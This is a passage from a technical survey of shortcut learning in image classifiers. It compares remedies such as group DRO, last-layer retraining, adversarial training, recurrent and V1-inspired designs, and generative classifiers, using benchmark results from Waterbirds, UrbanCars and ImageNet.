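Another approach leaves the images alone and changes how much each one counts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training images into groups by label and suspected shortcut, for example waterbirds on land. Instead of the average loss over all images, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

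θ* = argmin_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g.

The cow classifier, whose first training step favoured the background, shows why the weighting matters. If the usual and unusual images counted equally, that step would give

w_b = h × ½ × (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4) = 0

while the shape weight would still grow to 0.5h.

The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and measured its average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

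| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, run until it fits every image | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, run until it fits every image | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Group DRO works poorly if training runs too long. A large network can memorise all 56 exceptions, and once every group's loss is close to zero, the network has nothing more to learn from the worst group. Stopping early, or adding a heavy penalty on large weights, prevents this. On the celebrity photographs, ordinary training got 41.1% right in the worst group, while group DRO with early stopping got 88.3%.

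Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining most of the network may be unnecessary. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had features that could identify the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

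Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore keeps the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a new layer fitted on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful cue when most birds are in their usual surroundings.

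The method can only reweight features the network already has. The Waterbirds networks began with weights trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could use the harder image nearly as well as a network trained without the shortcut, but it could not when the digit always matched and the harder images were cars and trucks. So a network that ignores a cue in its answers may or may not still represent it.

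In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added shortcuts, such as a border and a colour tint. Retraining only the last layer clearly failed, with a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network on edited pictures. Last-layer retraining is also a weak remedy for the preference for texture. Fitting a new last layer on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% of a network trained on those pictures from the start.

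### Why someone has to know the shortcut

Group DRO needs a background label for every training image. Deep feature reweighting needs far fewer, but someone still has to assemble a set of images in which the background is uninformative, which they would do only if they already suspected the background. As the stars and moons example showed, the training images alone may not reveal which cue is the shortcut. Alavi cites a general version of this result, in which two accounts of how a set of images arose can both fit it exactly and still imply different answers about which cue will stay reliable elsewhere.

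Some methods try to infer the groups from a network's mistakes, but they commonly use labelled groups to choose their settings. Alavi's method automates more of the process. One model describes the pictures that the network got wrong or that were hard for it, and those it got right with high confidence. A language model then uses the differences between the descriptions to suggest possible shortcuts, such as "water in the background". The program edits that cue in new pictures and checks whether the network's score changes. If it does, the program retrains the network on edited pictures.

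When the program could use the benchmark's own tools for swapping backgrounds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.1% to 93.5%. When it had to use a general image editor instead, accuracy reached 80.0%. On the celebrity photographs, the version with the general editor did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method usually identified the right shortcut, but across the bird and car tests only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. The process also still relies on human knowledge, because it uses a language model to judge which differences belong to the context and which to the object.

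### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training targets the failures that more photographs are least likely to fix. Instead of asking for a low loss on each training image, it asks for a low loss on the worst image nearby:

θ* = argmin_θ (1/N) Σ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} [−log p_θ(y_i | x_i + δ)]

The attacker searches for the change δ, within the limit ε, that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the altered image with its original label. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the total change past the limit, the method replaces the image with the nearest allowed one before continuing. With ten steps, each weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

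When the method works, an attacker has to change what the picture shows. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an early success by Madry and colleagues, whose network for handwritten digits held up well until the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, reached about 4. By then the attack was erasing part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4, which would mislead a person too. The essay adds that some attacks still left meaningless specks, and that attacks that don't follow the gradient could find weaknesses.

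Photographs are much harder. In 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported a network that classified about 74% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under a standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. The previous record was about three points lower. The paper also predicted that accuracy under attack would grow slowly with the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of artificial training images, and would level off near 90%. Human accuracy on the attacked pictures seemed to level off at about the same point. On this estimate, adversarial training could eventually match people on this test, but only with an impractical amount of computation.

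According to the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed in 2018 that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher in the field, expected that no practical amount of computing would remove all the strange errors that a powerful search could find. The scaling estimate supports Christiano's view of the direction of progress, but it also suggests that removing the last errors would require very large resources.

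A toy problem from Gilmer and colleagues suggests why. They trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its decision boundary cut through one sphere or the other along most axes, so it would misclassify some points. A search aimed at those regions could find errors that random testing almost never would.

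The other limitation is the choice of attack. The formula protects against changes within the limit, on the assumption that they never alter the right answer, but not against a rotation, which can move thousands of pixels a long way without changing the object. A commenter on the essay argues that adversarial training therefore treats symptoms, by teaching a network to give certain features less weight. The poor results of adversarially trained networks on rotated and low-contrast pictures support that criticism. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks, but networks trained on the developmental diet usually did better on everyday distortions and needed less than a quarter of the computing time.

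### Learning from human judgements

Labels tell a network what an object is called, but not which other objects it resembles. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, added this information from a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. A model can imitate the choice by computing how similar its internal descriptions of each pair are. If s_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j, the probability that it leaves out k is

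e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk))

The researchers trained one model to imitate people's judgements of similarity, then used it to reshape the internal representations of other networks. Those networks then matched human judgements more closely and also did better on several out-of-distribution tests. These judgements mostly concern meaning, for example that a dog is more like a fish than like a lorry, and provide little information about how to recognise a dog from its outline.

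In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) added a training penalty that grows as the pixels that most affect the network's answer depart from the regions people consider important for recognition. Unusually among these remedies, the penalty improved both agreement with people and accuracy on ImageNet. But it controls only where in the image a network gets its evidence, so a network could rely on the right part of a cat's face and still use only the fur there.

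### Many views of one scene

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, by Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, tests networks trained on the kind of experience that, according to the training view, separate photographs can't provide. The most successful, VGGT, was trained on sets of images taken from different positions in the same scene. Its task was to estimate where each camera was and how far away each visible point was. Its design has no built-in geometry or concept of an object.

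VGGT also estimates how confident it should be about each distance. In simplified form, if its error at a pixel is e and its confidence is c, that pixel adds

c × e − α log c

to the loss, where α is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, but the second term rewards confidence. The total is lowest when c = α/e, so the network learns to be confident where it expects small errors. It should therefore be more confident about two views of one object than about views of two different objects.

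The researchers used this to give VGGT a test it had not been trained for. Each trial had two pictures of one object from different angles and one of another object, often very similar. The objects ranged from chairs to abstract shapes that nobody had seen. VGGT processed the pictures in pairs, and the researchers took the picture whose pairings had the lowest confidence as VGGT's answer. According to the study's conference abstract, 350 people took part.

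On a scale from 0% for guessing to 100% for a perfect result, people averaged 78.9% and VGGT 83.0%, a difference well within chance variation. VGGT was the first model to match people on this kind of test with arbitrary objects. DINOv2, which learned from single images, scored 28.5%. VGGT tended to be less confident about the trials that people got wrong. People were right in 63.0% of the trials in the group where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% in the group where it was most confident.

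This strongly supports the training view on one characteristic failure, the trouble with unfamiliar angles. But the comparison with DINOv2 exaggerates the gain. DINOv2 described each picture separately and the researchers then compared the descriptions, whereas VGGT could relate the two pictures point by point. VGGT also takes its input from a frozen copy of DINOv2, so much of the necessary information must already have been in DINOv2's output. As with the birds, part of the problem was that nothing had taught the network to use the information it had.

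VGGT's training also differed somewhat from human experience, because it learned from measured distances, whereas people infer depth from cues such as the difference between the two eyes' views. Three other multi-view networks in the same comparison did worse than people, so training on many views is not always enough. VGGT doesn't name objects, so it can't be tested for a loss of ImageNet accuracy. Its success shows that a network can learn to compare three-dimensional shapes, but a classifier built on it might still rely on texture or the background when those predict the label more easily.

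### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

Most of these experiments measure one shortcut at a time, but ordinary photographs contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a collection of images for studying two shortcuts together. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pick-up trucks. In the training images, 95% of the cars have a matching background and, independently, 95% stand next to a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car, so only 0.25% have neither.

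The table shows how many points a ResNet-50 lost when one or both cues were misleading, compared with its accuracy on the usual mix of images.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

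Li and colleagues tested four methods that were given labels for only one of two shortcuts. With every method, fixing that shortcut increased the damage from the other, which more than doubled in one case. But the damage when both cues were misleading became smaller every time.

Alavi's theory accounts for both results. In a simple linear model, each cue adds its strength to a total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it is misleading. The model is right when the total is positive. Suppose the car's shape has strength 3, the background 2 and the object 4. If only the object is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the model is right. If training then removes the influence of the background, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the model is wrong. The object's influence hasn't changed, but the background no longer helps to offset it. In the worst group, where the background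 and the object are both misleading, the same training raises the total from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to −1, which is closer to the right answer. In this model, removing a shortcut can never make the worst group worse. The model gets every group right once the shape outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together, so engineers don't have to find every shortcut.

Alavi found the same pattern in deep networks, using a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. Randomising the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but cut accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both the backgrounds and the watermarks raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

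The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues noticed that many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because it mistook other things for cartons. The watermark affected even CLIP. They report that retraining the last layer on restyled images increased the reliance on watermarks, since the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three images.

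Li and colleagues' own remedy trains a separate last layer for each shortcut, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, it reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading to 5.9 points, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point. It doesn't need labels for individual images, but someone has to list the shortcuts in advance.

Removing the influence of only some shortcuts can make a network less accurate when the others are misleading. When Alavi put eight shortcuts into the pictures of cats and dogs and removed the influence of four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Shortcuts can also be hard to detect when several are present. With all eight pointing to the same answer, changing one seldom changed the network's answer, because the other seven still supported it. A test that looked only for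 changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring how far each change moved the network's score revealed all eight.

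## What changes to architecture remove, and what they leave

A network's architecture determines which parts of an image it can compare and how many steps it has to compare them. New designs are often trained on new data, which makes it hard to tell what the design itself contributes. The most useful studies train several designs on the same images, or keep one design and change a single factor.

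### A second pass over hidden objects

Most of the networks discussed so far are feedforward, which means that information passes once from the pixels to the answer. A recurrent network runs some of its layers repeatedly, and each run also receives the results of the one before. In a simple version, the output h of a layer at step t is

h_t = f(W x + U h_(t−1))

where x is the layer's input, W and U are weights, and f is a nonlinear step. Some recurrent networks also have top-down feedback, which carries results from later layers back to earlier ones.

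A second pass could help when one object partly hides another. Suppose a bag covers half of a boot. The first pass produces a mixture of boot and bag features. Once the network has identified the bag, it can attribute some of those features to the bag and classify the boot from the rest. Statisticians call this explaining away, because one cause accounts for evidence that would otherwise point to another.

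Early experiments suggested that feedforward networks could not cope with overlapping or partly hidden objects. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that recurrent networks recognised overlapping digits better than feedforward networks of roughly the same size. In *Beyond core object recognition*, a recurrent network matched people on partly hidden objects, while a conventional feedforward one fell well behind. But a recurrent network performs more steps of computation than a feedforward one with the same number of layers, and the extra steps might explain the better results.

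*Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by training 23 network designs on the same small pictures, each showing two overlapping items, such as a pullover and a boot. The networks had to name both items, with 50 to 75% of the rear one hidden. Among networks with the same number of layers, the recurrent ones did better. But a feedforward network with 12 wide convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network, which ran for ten steps. Accuracy depended much more on the number of successive computations, up to about eight, than on the number of weights.

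The recurrent networks did learn to explain away. Almost all of them recognised the rear item better when they had to name the front item first than when they had to name only the rear one. Naming the rear item first did not help them recognise the front item, which was in full view. The researchers then replaced a network's internal state between its two steps with the state produced by an image that had a different front item. This made the network worse at naming the rear item, but hardly any worse at naming the front one.

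Feedforward networks could use the same strategy. When Kang and colleagues made them name the front item at an intermediate layer and the rear item at a later one, the networks identified the rear item better than versions with the order reversed. This is expected, because a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with a copy of its layers for each step. The recurrent version needs fewer weights and makes some solutions easier to learn, but it can't compute anything that the equivalent feedforward network can't.

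People may also explain away. In an online experiment, 41 participants who had passed quality checks saw a single item, then an overlapping pair, and named the rear item of the pair. They were right 76.5% of the time when the single item was the front one of the pair and 72.5% when it was random. Some of the difference could be because the random item distracted them.

The benefit of feedback for noisy pictures is less clear. In *Deep Feedback Models* (2025), a network with feedback classified 41.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and a feedforward network classified 36.3%. Under the heaviest noise, the scores fell to 27.8% and 26.0%. The feedback network was still more accurate, which the paper presents as greater robustness, but it lost 14 points to the noise while the feedforward network lost 10.

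Feedback can also change which evidence a network relies on. Tugsbayar et al. (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, added top-down feedback to otherwise identical networks that combined sights and sounds. A network with connections modelled on the human brain developed a lasting bias toward vision, like the one people have. The journal's editors judged the gains in robustness modest.

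### Joining contours without feedback

Researchers had also expected that joining fragments of an outline would require feedback or connections within a layer. The tests with broken outlines showed that existing networks mostly fail at this. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) used AlexNet to test whether a feedforward network could learn it.

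Each picture held 256 small striped patches. In half the pictures, 12 patches lined up along a hidden path. In the other half, those 12 patches stayed in the same places but pointed in random directions, so neither position nor density could reveal the path. A simple classifier used the output of one layer of the network to detect whether a path was present. When AlexNet had random weights, the classifier was less than 60% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Training AlexNet on ImageNet raised the best accuracy to 68%, and further training on the contour task raised it to 94.3%.

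The network had learned to do more than look for neighbouring patches with similar directions. Its accuracy fell nearly to chance when the researchers shifted the patches up to 8 pixels off the path, which broke the smooth line but kept neighbours close and at similar angles.

The size of a unit's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, turned out to matter a great deal. With filters of three by three pixels and no shrinking of the maps, the field after L layers is 2L + 1 pixels wide, so it grows with each layer. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the fields are 195 pixels wide. The researchers built similar networks whose largest fields were between 11 and 33 pixels wide, and trained them in the same way.

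| Widest receptive field in the fifth layer | ImageNet accuracy | Contour detection after training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 11 pixels | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| 17 pixels | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| 31 pixels | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| 33 pixels | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| 195 pixels (AlexNet, half-trained on ImageNet) | 50.2% | 89.3% |

The half-trained AlexNet was worse at naming objects than two of the four restricted networks, so better object recognition can't explain its lead on contours. Adding a later layer that covered the whole picture helped only the restricted networks whose earlier units could already span more than one patch. Gradually increasing the area each unit covered from layer to layer worked best, probably because each layer could join short stretches of contour that the previous layer had detected.

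With the right training, the contours that were hard for people were also hard for AlexNet. Doshi and colleagues compared the network's results with those of 78 people on 1,000 pairs of pictures. The correlation was only 0.19 when AlexNet was trained on every degree of curvature, partly because it did better than people on sharp bends. It was 0.77 when the network was trained only on gentle curves, which turned by 20 degrees from patch to patch. The highest correlation possible, given how consistent people's own results were, was about 0.79.

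So AlexNet's architecture could always have supported contour integration, but training on labelled photographs did little to teach it. This favours the training view for this failure. The evidence would be stronger if the network had joined contours without any practice on the task, and the researchers do not suggest that people learn this way. Without such practice, a vision transformer trained on photographs reached only 58%, although its patches can exchange information across the whole picture.

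Other limits do come from the design. People find it hard to judge whether two short lines are offset when a shape surrounds them, but the task gets easier again when more copies of the shape appear on either side. VGG-19 could show this effect after training on the line task, but did so clearly in only about two of seven successful runs. AlexNet could not learn to judge the surrounded lines even when trained on them directly, perhaps because its first layer samples the image too coarsely.

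### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

Engineers can also copy part of the brain directly. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, put a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, in front of ordinary convolutional networks. They called the result VOneNets. The front end is a bank of fixed filters that respond to stripes of a certain width and direction within a small window. In coordinates u and v turned to the filter's direction, each has the form

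g(u, v) = e^(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πu/λ + φ)

Here λ is the combined width of one light stripe and one dark stripe, σ and γ set the size and shape of the window, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Measurements from monkeys determine how often each setting occurs. The front end then adds random noise that grows with the response, as it does in real neurons, and the rest of the network trains as usual.

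VOneNets kept most of their accuracy on ImageNet. On a combined test of adversarial attacks and common distortions, they beat the ordinary networks by 18% and the best earlier methods by 3%.

The V1 front end gave weaker protection against attacks than it first appeared to. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the favourable comparison with adversarial training used attacks about a sixteenth of the usual strength. They tested a small network with the front end on CIFAR-10 at the usual strength, about 3% of each pixel's range. Under attack by projected gradient descent, it classified 9.5% of pictures correctly, about the same as guessing, while an adversarially trained network classified 31.5% correctly. An ordinary network scores zero, so the front end did provide some protection, but removing any one of its components eliminated nearly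 all of it.

A front end designed without any brain data resisted the attack better. Su and Kempe replaced the V1 model with a standard set of mathematical filters that analyse the image at several scales, followed by plain random noise. One version was 20.7% accurate under the same attack and 56.3% accurate on untouched pictures, close to the V1 network's 58.7%. This suggests that combining fixed filters with noise matters more for resisting attacks than closely imitating V1.

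For everyday distortions, the biological details seem more useful. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports that robustness fell by 8.7%, in relative terms, when the filter settings were drawn evenly from the whole range instead of in the proportions found in real neurons. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, placed a model of the retina before the V1 stage. Together, the two stages improved accuracy on distorted pictures by about 18% in one network and 21% in another, compared with 10.3% and 2.8% for V1 alone. These are relative gains, so an 18% improvement would raise an accuracy of 20% to 23.6%. They came with a loss of 3 to 4% of the accuracy on clean pictures.

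### Separate slots for separate objects

A front end changes the features a network starts from, but the network still mixes everything in the picture into one description. An object-centred network keeps several lists of numbers, called slots, and aims to have each one describe a single object. In the most common design, the slots compete for patches of the image. If s_ik measures how well patch i fits slot k, the slot's share of that patch is

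a_ik = e^(s_ik) / Σ_m e^(s_im)

Each patch's shares across the slots add up to one, so a patch that fits one slot well contributes little to the others. The network updates each slot with a weighted average of its patches, then repeats the process a few times. During training, a second network redraws part of the picture from each slot, and the combined parts have to match the original, so nobody needs to label the objects.

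A classifier that read only the cow's slot could not use the grass, but it could still use the cow's texture, which would be in the same slot. A classifier that read every slot could use the grass as before. The design therefore helps against background shortcuts only if something else picks out the right slot.

Early slot networks worked well on computer-generated scenes of plain coloured shapes. On photographs, a slot often captured an area of similar colour instead of an object, since such areas are easy to redraw. Later versions did better by reproducing the output of a network such as DINO instead of raw pixels, so part of their success on photographs comes from that network's training.

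Networks with explicit parts have a similar problem. Once a network has found a chair's seat, it can use Hinton's formula to calculate where a leg should be, but it still needs another way to find the seat. If its part detectors learn from labelled photographs, they can also learn shortcuts. Fixed spatial relations between parts suit a chair, but they describe a curled-up cat poorly.

### Choosing the label that makes the image most probable

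Generative classifiers change the question the network answers. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier estimates the probability of a label given the image. A generative classifier estimates how probable the image would be under each label, then applies Bayes' rule:

answer = argmax_y p(x | y) p(y)

If all labels are equally common, p(y) drops out. The idea is close to analysis by synthesis, but the system compares labels instead of whole scenes.

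Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned existing image generators into classifiers. For generators that remove noise, such as Google's Imagen, they added noise to the test picture and had the generator restore it using the description "A bad photo of a dog", then repeated this for every other class. The classifier's answer was the class whose restored pictures were closest to the original on average across different amounts of noise.

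Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, slightly above the human average of 96%. Two other generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, reached 93% and 92%. On the 17 sets of altered images from the comparison of 52 networks with 90 people, Imagen was about as accurate as people, and its error consistency with them was a record 0.31. All three generators were much worse than people at recognizing rotated pictures. They also had trouble producing rotated pictures on request, which suggests that a generative classifier has trouble recognizing the kinds of images its generator has trouble producing.

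Imagen had received the pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture, so these results may not show that learning to generate images makes a network see more as people do. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) shrank or blurred the pictures for an ordinary version of CLIP, without retraining it.

| Recogniser | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
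|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Shrinking the pictures was enough for CLIP to overtake Imagen on error consistency, so generation isn't needed to explain Imagen's record. Wolff and colleagues think blur helps because people in these tests saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to make much use of fine detail. They chose the amount of blur that scored best on the same test, which favours their result. But a filter based on separate measurements of human vision did almost as well, at 0.365.

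Blurring images does not fix a machine that has to recognise things. It made CLIP's errors more like a person's, partly by making CLIP less accurate, and CLIP learned nothing new about shape. A texture shortcut would return once the filter was removed.

Better evidence for generative classifiers comes from networks trained from scratch on the same images. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained both an ordinary ResNet-50 and a generative classifier on Waterbirds. The ResNet-50 classified 32.2% of the worst group correctly, and the generative classifier 79.4%. Overall accuracy was also higher with the generative classifier, at 96.8% compared with 88.8%, although its training did not identify which cue was the shortcut. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training set, accuracy was 90.8% with the generative classifier, compared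 with 78.3%.

The likely reason is that generative training avoids gradient starvation. Even when the background already gives the right answer, a generative classifier still has to account for the bird, because a picture with the right lake and a shapeless bird would match poorly. In an experiment with online comments, the gradient from typical examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier but stayed steady in the generative one.

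Learning about the whole image doesn't guarantee that the right cue wins. Suppose an image shows a cow's shape on sand, and shape and background are independent within each class. Let the cow's shape have a probability of 0.9 for cows and 0.001 for camels. If 5% of cows and 95% of camels stand on sand, the odds in favour of "cow" are

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.95) = 47

so the classifier is right. If only one cow in 10,000 stands on sand, the odds fall to about 0.09 and the classifier answers "camel". It has learned both cues, but still relies on the background when the exceptions are rare enough.

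Li and colleagues found similar limits. In a toy problem, a generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 training examples, while a discriminative one gave it significant weight until it had been trained on thousands. But when the intended cue became noisier, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and unusual cases. On the celebrity photographs, it scored 69.4% in the worst group, barely above the 68.9% of an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers from each class.

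Their image experiments also compared different designs. The generative network had 395 million weights and ResNet-50 has 26 million, although larger versions of ResNet did not close the performance gap. With the online comments, where the researchers matched the architectures exactly, accuracy in the worst group rose from 35.7% to 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

Generative classifiers are also slow. With 1,000 classes and 50 noisy copies of the picture for each class, a system would run its network 50,000 times to identify one object, while an ordinary classifier runs once. Li and colleagues say the method currently takes too much computation to be practical.

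### Mixing the two goals

A network can learn both tasks at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used a design that splits the probability of an image and its label into two terms:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term rewards correct classification and the second rewards a good model of images, but both are computed from the same class scores. For example, scores of 2 and 0 for "cat" and "dog" give "cat" a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 7 and 5, so an ordinary classifier treats the two cases alike. This design also treats the second image as about 148 times more probable, because adding 5 to every score multiplies p(x) by e^5.

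The researchers gave the generative term a weight of α and the discriminative term a weight of 1 − α, after adjusting for the size of their gradients. They trained 11 versions with the same architecture and data, from purely discriminative (α = 0) to purely generative (α = 1), and compared them with people on six tests. An intermediate mixture matched people best on every test. The best α was 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, 0.8 for being unsure about the same pictures, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the other tests.

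Some of this was to be expected, because a purely generative version never learns to assign labels and can hardly do well on tests that need them. Purely discriminative training never gave the best results either, which is more informative. Adding a generative goal raised the shape bias to nearly 70% in the best mixtures, well above that of an ordinary ResNet-50. But the mixtures had lower error consistency than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had learned from far more data.

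The experiment also weakens an earlier argument for the training view. Storrs and colleagues had found that networks trained without labels reproduced people's misjudgements of gloss better than networks trained with labels, but the two kinds of network also differed in architecture. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and found that purely discriminative training matched people better than purely generative training. An equal mixture of the two matched people better than either alone, so the training goal still mattered, but not in the way the original comparison suggested.

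### Cropping, zooming and drawing

Vision-language models can examine a picture again without any change to their networks. Software lets the model request a crop, an enlargement, a measurement or a line drawn on the picture, and feeds the result back as a new image. This works like recurrence, except that the loop passes through the image instead of through connections inside the network.

The simplest benefit of letting a model crop an image is resolution. If the model shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a word 24 pixels high becomes 6 pixels high and may be illegible. A crop 1,000 pixels wide from the original keeps the word at 24 pixels. A model that can draw on the image could count a hundred rings by marking each one as it goes, instead of keeping track of them in words.

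Neither tool addresses every error in the recent perception tests. Enlarging the speech bubble would make the letters of "cirto" clearer, but the model would still be biased toward reading a correctly spelled word. Cropping the image of the panda hidden in zigzag stripes could make the animal harder to recognize, because it is visible only in the pattern as a whole.

Tools can also help locate a fault. If cropping the image corrects the answer, the image network could represent the detail once it had enough pixels. If the error persists in a clear close-up, either the image network has lost the information or the language model has failed to use it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training a simple classifier on the image network's output, as Doshi and colleagues did with AlexNet's layers. If the classifier finds the answer, the output contains the information and the language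 model failed to use it. If it doesn't, the information may be missing, or in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

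## Whether errors can be removed while the system stays opaque

Most of the remedies so far worked without anyone working out how the network reached its answers. Engineers changed the data, the loss or the design, then counted the errors again. The count often fell sharply, so engineers can remove known errors from a system that stays opaque, but finding the errors that remain is much harder.

### Four combinations

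Whether a network relies on heuristics depends on what it computes, but how opaque it is depends partly on the people studying it, since a better tool can make a network more transparent without changing its outputs. The table gives examples of each combination of these two properties.

| | Fairly transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on local cues | BagNet | An ordinary ResNet-18 |
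| Uses arrangement or three-dimensional form | JIM (line drawings only) | DINOv2, VGGT |

BagNet averages its patch scores, so anyone can see how much each patch added to the score for "dog". But a deep network scores the patches, so it remains unclear why a patch of fur got the score it did. DINOv2 passes many of the visual anagrams and VGGT compares unfamiliar shapes as well as people do, but nobody can write out the steps either takes to reach an answer. JIM's makers can explain its answers because they gave its units definite roles, such as representing a cone or the relation "above". None of the systems compared so far combines that kind of structure and transparency with good recognition of photographs.

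Removing errors doesn't necessarily make a network easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people could predict what activates single units in nine networks. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time (chance is 50%), but did much worse when the two pictures differed less. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet from 2014, although some had far more weights or were trained on 400 million images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was easier to understand than the ordinary one only when the example pictures were computer-generated, and real photographs still helped people more than generated pictures did.

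*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what changes inside a network when its errors fall. Further training on 10,000 blurred photographs raised a vision transformer's accuracy on new blurred ones from 64.9% to 75.3%, but hardly improved its accuracy on noisy pictures. Near the end of the network, blur still disturbed the internal features about as much as before. The network may mainly have learned to make better use of features it already had, as the bird classifiers did when researchers retrained only their last layer.

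Some evidence suggests that robustness and transparency can go together, but it comes from a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of the small model GPT-2 on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Reproducing 95% of the model's performance took 16,000 internal connections in the ordinary version but only 2,000 in the adversarially trained version. At 70%, however, the ordinary version needed fewer connections. Because the study covers one task in one small model, it is weak evidence that the same would hold in vision.

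### What researchers have found inside vision networks

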